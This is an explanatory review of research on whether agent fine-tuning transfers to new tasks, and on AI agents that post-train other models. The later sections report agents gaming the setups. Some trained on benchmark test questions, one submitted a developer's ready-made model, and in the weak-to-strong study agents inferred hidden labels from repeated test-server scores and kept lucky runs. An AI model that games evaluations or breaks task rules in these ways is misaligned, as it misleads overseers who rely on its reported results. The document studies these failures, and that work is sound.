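Here "agent" is the points the agent earns, "random" is the points a player making random moves earns, and "reference" is the points a program written for that game earns. If random play earns 2 points, the reference program 10 and the agent 6, the agent's score is (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5. The overall score is the average of the six category scores.

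The reference programs also supplied the training data. Each example contains a grid and the program's next move, without any explanation or record of earlier moves. Berseth fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 250,000 of these examples, an average of about 1,700 for each game at each level. The trained model scored 0.447, compared with 0.309 for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which had no training on the games.

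| Category | Qwen before training | Qwen after training | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.223 | 0.568 | 0.456 |
| Planning | 0.313 | 0.557 | 0.334 |
| Reasoning | 0.124 | 0.445 | 0.131 |
| Memory | 0.248 | 0.413 | 0.348 |
| Generalisation | 0.327 | 0.350 | 0.437 |
| Multi-agent | 0.134 | 0.348 | 0.150 |
| Overall | 0.228 | 0.447 | 0.309 |

The "before" column shows the untrained model's score with its best harness, which included an instruction to think in a few sentences before each move. When the untrained model had to answer with a move immediately, it scored 0.023. After training, it scored about the same without the thinking step (0.447) as with it (0.444). Changing the instructions, without any training, could therefore produce nearly half of the rise from 0.023 to 0.447.

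Training barely helped with the generalisation games, in which the agent has to work out a rule from demonstrations, cross a changing maze, or cope with unreliable information about the grid. Increasing the training examples from 120,000 to 250,000 raised the overall score from 0.354 to 0.447, but the generalisation score slipped from 0.357 to 0.350. Copying a program's moves may be a poor way to learn how to adapt, since the examples don't include the reasons for the moves. However, this category has only three games, and Berseth gives no margin of error for GPT-5 mini, so GPT-5 mini's lead on generalisation is less certain than the trained model's overall lead.

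The category's name can also mislead. The training examples came from the same set of games as the test, including the generalisation games. The category therefore measures whether an agent can adapt during a game, and gives little evidence of how it would do on a game it had never practised.

### Why the comparison is not equal

Berseth states that the agents being compared did not have equal amounts of training. GPT-5 mini had no practice on the games, while Qwen had 250,000 correct moves to copy. The third kind of agent was a set of 148 small networks, one for each game and level, which learned by trial and error from images of the grid. Each network had 2 million moves of practice. They scored 0.287 overall but led the multi-agent category with 0.432. The three kinds of agent also differed in how they were trained and how the game was shown to them.

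Qwen practiced on examples of these games, but GPT-5 mini's training probably used far more computing power in total, although OpenAI has not published the figure. There is no obvious way to compare a large amount of general training with a small amount of specific practice. Training both models on the same examples would show which one learns such games better, but nobody trained GPT-5 mini on them.

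The harness may also have hurt GPT-5 mini's performance. It limited the model to 100 tokens (words or word pieces) per move and gave it no record of its earlier moves. The trained Qwen model had no record either, but it no longer needed to reason in writing, so the token limit did not hurt it. A buyer could give GPT-5 mini a higher limit. GPT-5 mini is also one of OpenAI's cheaper models. Berseth could not afford to test the flagship models, so the result is very weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

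The trained model learned more than a set of fixed routes, because on test layouts it won 65% of games at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest, compared with 49% and 19% for GPT-5 mini. But it had practised every type of game at every level, so the next thing to check is how it performs on other types of task.

### New types of task

Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, checked this with ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores through text. It has six types of task, such as cleaning or heating an object, and the official test uses new tasks of the same types. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on all six types solved 94.1% of the test tasks, while the benchmark's own scripted expert solved 89.6%.

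The team then trained four models on only the easier task types and tested them on both the easier and the harder types. The same Qwen model solved 86.3% of new tasks of the easier types and 21.3% of the harder ones. The figures were 98.6% and 34.4% for Ministral 3, which has 8 billion parameters, and 61.6% and 1.6% for Gemma 3, which has 4 billion. A developer who looked only at the official test would not have seen these gaps.

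The scores drop partly because the held-out types are harder. Before any training, Ministral solved 8% of the easier tasks and none of the harder ones. Its 34.4% is therefore a real improvement on tasks it never practised, though far below 98.6%. Practice carried over partially, and much less than you would expect from the official test.

The researchers also made the training carry over better by putting records of two similar past attempts in the prompt, both during training and in the test, so that the model could learn to use examples. Ministral then solved 88.5% of the harder tasks. This is useful for developers, but it isn't quite the same as solving unpractised types of task without help, because the examples in the test came from those types. The method worked less well on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science tasks, where Ministral's score on the unpractised types rose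 from 15.6% to 42.2% and Gemma's did not improve.

### Clicking where the button used to be

Another way to see what an agent has learned is to alter its input. *Agent-ScanKit* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) did this with agents that operate phones and computers by looking at the screen. It took steps that an agent had performed correctly and changed the screenshot in one of three ways: covering the button the agent needed with a black block, erasing the button and filling in the background, or cutting out the quarter of the screen that contained the button and enlarging it to full size.

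An agent that reads the screen should notice when a button is missing, and should still find the button when the picture is enlarged. An agent that has memorised positions will keep clicking the old spot after the button is removed, and will miss the button when it has moved.

OS-Genesis-8B, an 8-billion-parameter agent, fits the second description almost perfectly. Its accuracy, originally 100%, fell by only 7.4 points when the button was covered but by 96.2 points when the picture was enlarged. In the enlarged picture, the agent clicked close to the button's old position 95.6% of the time. Other agents had more mixed results. AgentCPM-GUI, for example, lost 49.8 points when the button was covered and 42.9 when the picture was enlarged, so it reacted to the missing button about half the time but also often failed to find one that had moved.

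Covering the button is the weaker of these tests, because the black block marks the spot and a person who knows the app might reasonably press where the "confirm" button always is. Enlarging the picture is more convincing, because the right answer stays visible. All 11 agents in this test lost at least 36 points, though part of the loss may come from the strangeness of the image, since a phone wouldn't normally display an enlarged quarter of a screen.

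Cheng and colleagues also ran 18 agents on several benchmarks and found that success fell on longer tasks. ByteDance's UI-TARS-7B completed 55% of tasks on AndroidControl when it received an instruction for each step. On GUI-Odyssey, which has longer phone tasks that often involve several apps, it completed 1%.

Much of this fall is due to GUI-Odyssey's longer tasks, which average about 15.4 steps, compared with about 6.5 for AndroidControl. An agent has to get every step right to complete a task. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. UI-TARS-7B got 89.6% of steps right on AndroidControl, so by this formula it should complete 0.896^6.5, or about 49%, of tasks, which is close to the actual figure. At the same accuracy, it would complete about 18% of tasks with 15.4 steps. The rest of the fall comes from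 its accuracy on each step, which dropped to 65.3% on GUI-Odyssey. This drop in accuracy might reflect a failure to transfer, though GUI-Odyssey's steps may also just be harder.

The results on other platforms are mixed, although the researchers' summary describes a sharp fall for all models. UI-TARS-7B got only 12.2% of steps right on GUI-Act, a phone benchmark. But on OmniAct, it got 61.4% on desktop tasks and 73.3% on web tasks. The web score is slightly above the 71.8% it got on AndroidControl when given only the overall goal. OmniAct tasks are single steps, and nearly all are clicks, the action these agents had practised most, so an agent can do well on them even when the platform is new to it.

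### Command-line training that carried over

Training sets for command-line agents give the best evidence that training on seemingly narrow tasks can improve performance on other tasks. These training sets grew quickly in 2026, after the Nvidia effort by Pi and colleagues. Most teams test their models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version of the 89-task benchmark.

In *WorkBorne*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 7,882 tasks around real files from the web. One task is to move the scheduling code from one study program into another, so that flashcards come up for review at the right time. A strong model, Kimi K3, attempted the tasks in 14 harnesses, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the attempts. The team then fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, on the 15,485 transcripts that scored at least 8 out of 10.

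Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, used a smaller set of longer transcripts, called TerminalHorizon. After building a task, they had a separate agent try it. They rebuilt the task if the agent could skip the difficult part, for example because the files already contained the function it was supposed to write. The final set has 2,852 transcripts from the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaging 53 turns each.

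*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on 13,565 tasks generated with a language model. Another model reviewed the first versions of the tasks and judged that 76.4% had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% gave away the answer. The reviewing model then repaired the tasks before training.

| Training set | Qwen model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Other agent benchmarks |
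|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 9 billion | 20.5% → 29.6% | |
| WorkBorne | 27 billion | 43.1% → 61.8% | ClawEval: 75.0 → 80.2 |
| WorkBorne | 35 billion | 39.7% → 48.3% | ClawEval: 74.7 → 78.3 |
| TerminalHorizon | 27 billion | 46.8% → 60.7% | AutomationBench: 5.5% → 17.2%; VitaBench: 20.5% → 31.8% |

The two teams that started from the same 27-billion-parameter model measured its score before training at 43.1% and 46.8%. A difference of a few points between studies therefore means little, but the gains of 14 and 19 points are much too large to dismiss for that reason.

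All three teams looked for overlap with the test. Ivison and colleagues searched their task descriptions for runs of 13 words or word pieces shared with Terminal-Bench, and found none. Zhou and colleagues searched the full transcripts as well as the instructions, measured how many shorter phrases they shared with the test, and read the 33 most similar pairs of tasks. They also found no overlap. Zou and colleagues report removing benchmark material before training. These checks make it unlikely that the results come from memorised answers. The check by Zhou and colleagues is the most convincing, because reading the closest pairs can also catch paraphrases. The checks can't rule out that the agents benefited from practice on similar tasks, because the training tasks are meant to resemble the benchmark's.

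The results on other benchmarks are therefore more informative. TerminalHorizon's transcripts all come from a command line, yet the trained model did better at automating office work (AutomationBench), at service tasks (VitaBench) and at customer service for an airline and a shop. Its score on the airline tasks rose from 79.0% to 84.5%. It also improved slightly on mathematics tests, although its gain on the 2025 AIME, a 30-question competition, from 86.7% to 93.3% amounts to two more correct answers. Training that taught only the habits of one benchmark would not explain the gains on office and service tasks. A plausible explanation is that all of this work requires the same basic skills, such as checking results and keeping track of a long job.

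WorkBorne's gains also carried over to ClawEval, a set of 161 general agent tasks that runs in its own harness. The 27-billion-parameter model's average score rose by about 5 points there, compared with 19 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The untrained model already did well on ClawEval, so it had less room to improve. Training closed about a third of the gap to a perfect score on Terminal-Bench and about a fifth on ClawEval.

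Terminal-Bench gains do not always come with more reliable work on other tasks. Zhou and colleagues also tested two rival models of the same size, RST and Facet, on ClawEval. Both score higher than the untrained Qwen model on Terminal-Bench, and both solved more ClawEval tasks at least once in three attempts. But the untrained model solved 63.4% of tasks on all three attempts, compared with 59.6% for RST and 57.8% for Facet. A user who needs an agent to work every time might have been better off with the untrained model. Pi and colleagues' largest model solved only 4.4% of tasks on all three attempts. It started from an older Qwen model whose ClawEval score the comparison leaves out, so we can't tell whether training helped or hurt it.

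### Is the gain specific to the harness?

Developers usually train and test agents in the same harness, which can make it hard to separate skill from familiarity with the software. TerminalHorizon's transcripts come from Terminus-2, the harness used for its Terminal-Bench scores. WorkBorne's transcripts come from 14 harnesses, but 7.8% of the transcripts are from Terminus-2. Ivison and colleagues trained and tested in their own harness.

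Ivison and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on 13 different sets of tasks, using the same method and harness. One set, SWE-Smith, consists almost entirely of software engineering tasks and targets a different benchmark, SWE-bench. Training on it still raised the model's Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 20.5% to 27.3%, about three-quarters of the gain from their own set, which covers Terminal-Bench's range of subjects much more evenly. So most of the gain did not depend on tasks made to resemble Terminal-Bench. It may have come from general skill with a command line or from practice with the harness, and the comparison can't separate the two.

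In the same experiment, training on a dataset called TerminalTraj raised the score on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier companion test, from 49.4% to 52.5% but lowered the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 20.5% to 15.9%. The team had used the Lite scores to choose the best version from each training run. A small gain on the test used to guide development can evidently come with a loss on a closely related one.

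Ivison and colleagues say that their gains carry over to other harnesses and tasks, and Zhou and colleagues' tests offer some outside support. In those tests, the 27-billion-parameter TMax model solved 67.7% of ClawEval tasks on all three attempts, slightly more than WorkBorne's 66.5%. However, Zou and colleagues list the TMax model's base as the newer Qwen3.6, so some of its lead over the untrained Qwen3.5 may not come from the training.

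The harness matters even more when a small trained agent is compared with a large general one. Zhou and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 at 70.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, about 8 points above their own model, WorkBorne, at 61.8%. *T1* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for terminal agents, gives the same figure for Opus in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, but only 63.8% in Terminus-2. WorkBorne was also tested in Terminus-2, so the gap in the same harness is about 2 points. The gap might be larger with equal time limits. Zhou and colleagues allowed four hours for each task, and Opus may not have had as long. Buchanan and colleagues found that longer limits help agents in Terminus-2 considerably.

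On ClawEval, the trained 27-billion-parameter model averaged 80.2, almost the same as Opus 4.6's 80.6. Opus was more consistent, solving 70.8% of tasks on all three attempts, compared with 66.5% for the trained model. The small model still did much better than one would expect from Agentick's generalisation games. But the untrained Qwen model had already scored 75.0, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 76.6, so good small models may simply do nearly as well as large ones on ClawEval.

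### Does size predict transfer?

The evidence does not support a simple rule that larger models transfer better after training. Zhou and colleagues concluded something close to this, that a model needs more active parameters to get the full benefit of long, complicated examples. Their 27-billion-parameter model gained 18.7 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and about 5 on ClawEval. Their 35-billion-parameter model, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, gained 8.6 and under 4.

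Zou and colleagues' results make it doubtful that active parameters explain the gap Zhou and colleagues found. Zou and colleagues trained the same two models on their own data and got nearly equal gains on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 13.9 points for the first and 13.1 for the second. A third model with 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, gained 15.0. The gap may instead come from the training data or settings. Zou and colleagues compared the three sizes only on Terminal-Bench, the target benchmark, so their result does not show whether the larger models did better elsewhere.

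The UI-TARS agents in Cheng and colleagues' study cover a wider range of sizes and several benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of steps that each got right:

| UI-TARS size | AndroidControl | GUI-Odyssey | GUI-Act, phone | GUI-Act, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 67.7 | 45.3 | 42.8 | 47.5 |
| 7 billion | 71.8 | 50.7 | 12.2 | 33.2 |
| 72 billion | 73.7 | 56.7 | 46.0 | 49.4 |

Scores rise with size on GUI-Odyssey, where the largest agent leads the smallest by 11 points. But on both GUI-Act tests, the smallest agent comes within about 3 points of an agent 36 times larger, and the middle one does much worse than either. On the phone test, the middle agent chose the right type of action only 19% of the time, which looks more like a problem with that agent's output than an effect of size. The study also has no scores from before the agents were trained, so we can't tell how much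 the training added to each score.

Ferraz and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model did worst on new types of household task, but it came from a different family from the others and was also the weakest on the types it had practised. Only Zhou and colleagues report scores on a second kind of agent benchmark, before and after training, for more than one size of model, and they tested just two models. A proper test would train several sizes of model from one family on the same tasks and measure each on unrelated work before and after training.

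There is better evidence that the variety of the training data matters, at least for new tasks of the same kind. For a fixed number of examples, Zhou and colleagues compared collecting more sets of files with writing more tasks about the sets they already had. More sets of files gave better Terminal-Bench scores at every number of examples where the two methods could differ. The first 1,000 examples, each from a different set of files, raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score from 43.1% to 52.8%, about half of the gain it eventually got from all 15,485. This quick rise suggests that much of the early training brought out skills the model already had.

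## AI agents told to raise another model's score

In nearly all the cases so far, people ran the training loop. In 2026, several research groups gave the whole loop to AI agents. An agent receives a small model, a target benchmark and some computing time, and must return a better model. Researchers can repeat this many times under the same rules and record each attempt in full. But an agent told to raise a score may do so in ways the rules forbid.

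### Ten hours on one GPU

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test that most later work uses. It combines four base models with seven benchmarks, giving 28 pairs. The models, which have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, are two from the Qwen3 family, SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face and Gemma-3-4B from Google. For each pair, the agent gets ten hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip for training AI models. It can use the internet but has to write its own training code and find its own data. The leading agents tried each pair three times.

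In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Before training, the model solved none of the 20 problems the agent first tested it on. The agent found public programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove anything that resembled HumanEval, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The job timed out nearly six hours later, when it was 38% complete. After the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and found a missing file, the model scored 28.7% on 150 problems. A final round of training with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The agent's own model calls cost $4.62.

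An agent could run the benchmark's scoring script as often as time allowed. The rules let it read the test questions and try versions of the model on them, and forbade only training on them. Final scores therefore include some luck, because the agent could choose the version that happened to score best on those questions.

The overall score is a weighted average, in which the weight of benchmark i is proportional to

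1 / (tunedᵢ − baseᵢ).

Here baseᵢ is the average score of the four untouched models, and tunedᵢ is the average score of the versions their developers fine-tuned for general use. The gap between the two is 27.5 points on AIME 2025, the mathematics competition, and 83.5 points on function calling. Each benchmark's weight is inversely proportional to its gap, so a point on AIME counts about three times as much as a point on function calling. An agent that closes the whole gap on any one benchmark adds about 6.2 points to its overall score.

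| Benchmark | Weight | Untouched models | Untouched, shown examples | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.23 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 0.22 | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 0.18 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.11 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
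| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.09 | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 0.09 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 0.07 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, which is 36% of the way to the developers' score of 51.1%. Much of this gain was possible without training, since the original models scored 18.1% when Rank and colleagues put a few solved examples in the prompt. Opus 4.6's lead of about 5 points over that figure comes entirely from the function-calling benchmark. On the other six benchmarks taken together, the models it trained did slightly worse than the original models given examples.

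That comparison is a little harsh on the agents, because their models had to answer without examples on every benchmark except GSM8K. Training had at least made the examples unnecessary. But the comparison suggests that the models mostly learned to present what they already knew. Before the agents trained them, the models averaged 8.5% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They often gave answers in a form that the grader did not accept. Rank and colleagues expected that teaching models to follow instructions and use the right format would bring the overall score to about 30%, and that much higher scores would take better methods.

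### Beating Google's version at function calling

On function calling, agents sometimes trained models to higher scores than the developers did. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's general-purpose version scored 67%. The same agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the version from Hugging Face, which had specifically trained its model to use tools.

In this benchmark, the model reads a request and a description of a function (a small piece of software it can use), and must write the exact command that calls it. If the request is for the temperature in Oslo in Celsius, the right answer might be get_temperature(city="Oslo", unit="celsius"). A model that replies with a sentence instead gets no credit, even if it understood the request.

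This makes format unusually important, and fine-tuning teaches format very effectively. The models scored 1.5% before fine-tuning, and they probably didn't misunderstand nearly every request. But solved examples in the prompt raised the score only to 1.7%, while they helped a lot on most of the other benchmarks. There may have been too few examples to show the required format, or the models may have lacked part of the skill. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from learning the format and how much came from choosing better functions and values.

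Google had to build a model that could chat, reason, write code and handle many languages, whereas the agent only had to raise a model's score on one benchmark. Rank and colleagues accept that ten hours of training for function calling alone produces a more specialised model, but they did not measure what the trained models had lost on other tasks. A later benchmark, *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), extends the test to multimodal models, which handle images or other media as well as text, and also scores them on tasks that the agent was not trying to improve.

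Another reason to be careful with the 89% is that the public copy of the function-calling benchmark labels its test questions as training data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on them. Over 12 function-calling runs, this happened with three of the four base models. A run found to break the rules receives the untouched model's score, so the run that reached 89% presumably passed the check. But its score was far above the agent's average of 30.8% on this benchmark. Later agents' results make an honest 89% more believable. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, averages 94% on function calling across all four base models.

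Rank and colleagues also count a win on GPQA, where an agent raised Gemma-3-4B's score to 33%, compared with 31% for Google's version. GPQA has 448 questions, so each score has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and a 2-point lead could easily be luck.

### Stronger agents and broken rules

The weak agents GLM 4.7, Qwen3 Max and Kimi K2 Thinking all scored at or just below the 7.5% of the untouched models. Many of Qwen3 Max's runs ended within three hours without producing a usable model. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) scored 9.9%, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 17.1%, and Opus 4.6, a few months later, 23.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 21.4%, too close to Opus 4.6 to rank the three reliably, because averages moved by one to two points between repeats.

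The harness greatly affected some agents' scores. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex but 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Opus 4.5 did equally well in OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code.

Another AI agent read the code from each run to catch rule-breaking. Among the newer agents, it flagged contamination 23 times, across five of them. Opus 4.6 received 12 flags in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received none. The breaches included training on test questions, on lightly altered copies of them, and on other datasets that contained benchmark problems. In a separate breach, Kimi K2.5 submitted a model already fine-tuned by its developer after its own attempts at training had failed.

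The results offer little support for Rank and colleagues' suggestion that more capable agents break the rules more because they are better at finding ways to do so. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall with no flags, and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 17.8% with one substantive flag. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 both broke rules several times and scored only about 10%. Which company made the model seems to matter more than the model's overall ability, though the sample is small and the judge can miss violations or flag runs that broke no rules.

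The flags may have lowered Opus 4.6's score. Eight of its 12 flags were on HumanEval, where it had only 12 runs. If each flag was on a different run, two-thirds of those runs received the untouched model's score. That could explain why Opus 4.6 averaged 24.7% on HumanEval while Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, scored 42.4%.

An agent can break a rule without planning to cheat. Early in one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it must not use an outside model to write training data. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts, it used an outside model to write the data. The researchers think the rule was no longer in the agent's working memory, which holds a limited amount of text.

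It is also hard to separate training from cheating. Rank and colleagues count it as contamination when an agent studies the test questions its model got wrong and writes new training data aimed at those failures. Human developers do much the same in ordinary training, but PostTrainBench had no separate held-out tasks, so the agent could study the same questions that were later used to score its model.

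### Higher scores later in 2026

Agents had improved a lot by November 2026. *TrainExplorer* (2026) compares newer agents under the same limits of ten hours and one GPU. The last column of this table is the weighted average across the six benchmarks other than function calling.

| Agent | Overall | Function calling | Other six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 23.2 | 75.9 | 19.0 |
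| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 31.7 | 47.9 | 30.4 |
| Kimi K3 in Claude Code | 32.0 | 9.7 | 33.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 32.9 | 47.1 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.2 | 94.4 | 31.5 |
| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | 39.0 | 92.0 | 34.7 |
| Developers' versions | 51.1 | 85.0 | 48.4 |

Models that the agents have not trained average 19.4% on the other six benchmarks when shown a few examples. Opus 4.6's models had not beaten that average, but the newer agents' models beat it by 11 points or more. They also exceed the 30% overall score that Rank and colleagues thought better formatting could deliver, so the newer agents are probably teaching their models more than formatting. Their models still score far below the developers' versions on the hardest material. On AIME 2025, models trained by GPT-5.6 Sol average 7.5%, compared with 29.2% for the developers' versions.

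The ranking depends heavily on the function-calling benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol's whole lead over Opus 4.8 comes from it, and Kimi K3 would rank above both without it. Kimi K3 scored 9.7% on that benchmark, close to the untouched models' score. Disqualified runs are also given the untouched models' score, so Kimi K3's result may reflect failed or disqualified runs more than a lack of skill.

The two GLM-5.2 rows are useful to compare because they use the same underlying model, once in Claude Code and once in TrainExplorer. TrainExplorer provides a library built from over 300 papers on training methods. One agent uses the library to list promising strategies, and other agents then change one part of the training process at a time to tell which change helped. In Claude Code, the model tended to settle on fine-tuning and then adjust the details. It switched to a different strategy in 9.5% of cases,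 compared with 37.5% in TrainExplorer.

A better harness can also help a weak agent. GLM-4.7 made no progress in the original study, but with a tool for generating training data, it averages 33.4% in *ANDES* (2026), above Opus 4.8 in its ordinary harness. Its earlier failure seems to have had more to do with managing a long project than with understanding how to train a model.

### Training for several benchmarks at once

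PostTrainBench lets an agent train a separate model for each benchmark, while developers normally release one model for everything. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to train one model for six of the benchmarks together, covering mathematics, coding, tool use, science and health.

Liu and colleagues had an agent first list options for the data, the mixture of subjects and the training settings. The agent then proposed combinations of these options, and a statistical model fitted to the results so far predicted which one was most worth trying next. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, this method brought Qwen3-1.7B to an average of 41.1, compared with 15.4 for the best existing method. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent and the larger Qwen3-4B, the averages were 53.8 and 40.8. The method picked its final model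 by its scores on the target benchmarks, so these results don't show how the models would do on anything else.

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance project, gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents the base model Qwen3-4B and six tasks. The agents could share ideas and trained models, and people gave them no advice on research. The researchers also prepared a twin of each task, which tested the same skill on different material, and did not tell the agents that the twins existed. If the agents practised on programming problems from 2024, for instance, the twin used problems from 2025.

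After 104 hours, the team's model averaged 67.3 on the practised tasks and 48.2 on the hidden ones, up from 15.9 and 9.2. Alibaba's instruction-following version of the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored 66.5 and 47.9.

| Skill | Agents' model, practised tasks | Alibaba's version, practised tasks | Agents' model, hidden tasks | Alibaba's version, hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 38.4 | 44.2 | 33.3 | 42.5 |
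| Logic | 63.0 | 79.5 | 62.5 | 77.7 |
| Code | 51.1 | 45.1 | 37.9 | 33.6 |
| Knowledge | 70.4 | 64.1 | 43.3 | 36.5 |
| Following instructions | 85.2 | 84.1 | 37.6 | 30.3 |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 95.6 | 81.8 | 74.7 | 66.8 |
| Average | 67.3 | 66.5 | 48.2 | 47.9 |

Both models score lower on the hidden tasks, partly because several of those tasks are harder. The agents' model keeps its position relative to Alibaba's, which it wouldn't if it had only memorised answers or adapted to particular questions. This is the best evidence so far that agents can raise a set of scores without overfitting to the test items.

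The result is weaker as evidence of general skill, because each hidden task is closely related to a practised one. Some, such as the logic puzzles, are the other half of the same collection, so familiarity with the format would carry over. The tie also depends on ALFWorld, the simulated household, where the agents trained their model on records of expert play. Without ALFWorld, their model would trail Alibaba's by 1.8 points on the practised tasks and 1.2 on the hidden ones. But the household training did carry over quite well. The model completed three-quarters of the hidden household tasks, which were of two types it had never practised.

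The agents mostly combined known methods. They fine-tuned on public examples, used reinforcement learning, averaged the weights of each other's models, and then trained the result on its own shortest correct answers. They were not allowed to consult a stronger model, but stronger models had written most of the public data they used. Other versions of the same model that reason at length before answering still score much higher, and Alibaba's best version scores 80.5 and 63.0.

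Computing power also helps explain why these agents reached the developer's level and those in PostTrainBench did not. The four agents used about 3,100 hours of GPU time, roughly 300 times as much as one PostTrainBench run allows. They also received working starter code. The project cost about $11,800. Reaching a score of about 60 on the practised tasks cost $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000 more.

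With so many versions to choose from, luck could have inflated the winner's score. The agents noticed this and retested 23 of their best versions. The first score was higher than the average of the later ones in 19 cases, and the average difference across all 23 was 0.4 points. The researchers therefore reported averages of several tests. This inflation is tiny compared with a gain of 51 points.

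### A strong model with a weak teacher

Agents can also search for new training methods instead of training one model. Anthropic tried this on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from the labels of a much weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. In the main task, a model reads two chatbot answers and predicts which one is better. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

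PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

"Student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak teacher, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after training on the correct labels. For example, if the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23 at best. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000. They shared their findings and reached 0.97, so the student did almost as well as if it had seen the correct labels.

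Some of the agents' methods were simple. One first trained the student on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then continued more gently on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Others were much more elaborate. One combined the outputs of 16 separately trained students and reached 0.93.

The comparison with people is not very fair. The two researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more time. More importantly, the agents could submit predictions to the test server as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into development data. Some agents trained the same method many times with different random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built on it. Others found patterns in the data that revealed the answer without the teacher's help, or used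 the returned scores to work out some of the hidden labels. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, says the team detected such entries and disqualified them.

Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents used their submissions more carefully and went back to the same tricks. Testing the methods on different data was a better check.

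The team applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, where the task is to judge whether a solution is correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. This is good evidence that the agents had not merely exploited a quirk of the chat data. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code.

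One of the methods did less well with a larger model. Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training systems, and it added only 0.5 points, which could have been noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it was one with a PGR of 0.78. The method needs the strong model to have clear preferences between answers before training, and Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak under the simple scoring the team used. The trial shows that a high score on two small models was a poor guide to what would work on a large one, though it can't show that the best method would also fail.

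Wen and colleagues also kept a second test set for each subject, whose questions were different from or harder than those in the training set. The second sets for mathematics and coding did not expose the shortcuts, because the same patterns worked on the new questions. The researchers recommend letting agents work on several subjects at once and testing their methods on entirely new datasets.

The agents did best when each began from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, they soon converged on similar ideas and reached a PGR a little under three times the human result. The four ByteDance agents, which had no such suggestions, also converged, and within an hour all of them had chosen the same collection as their main training data.

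### When the agent writes the report

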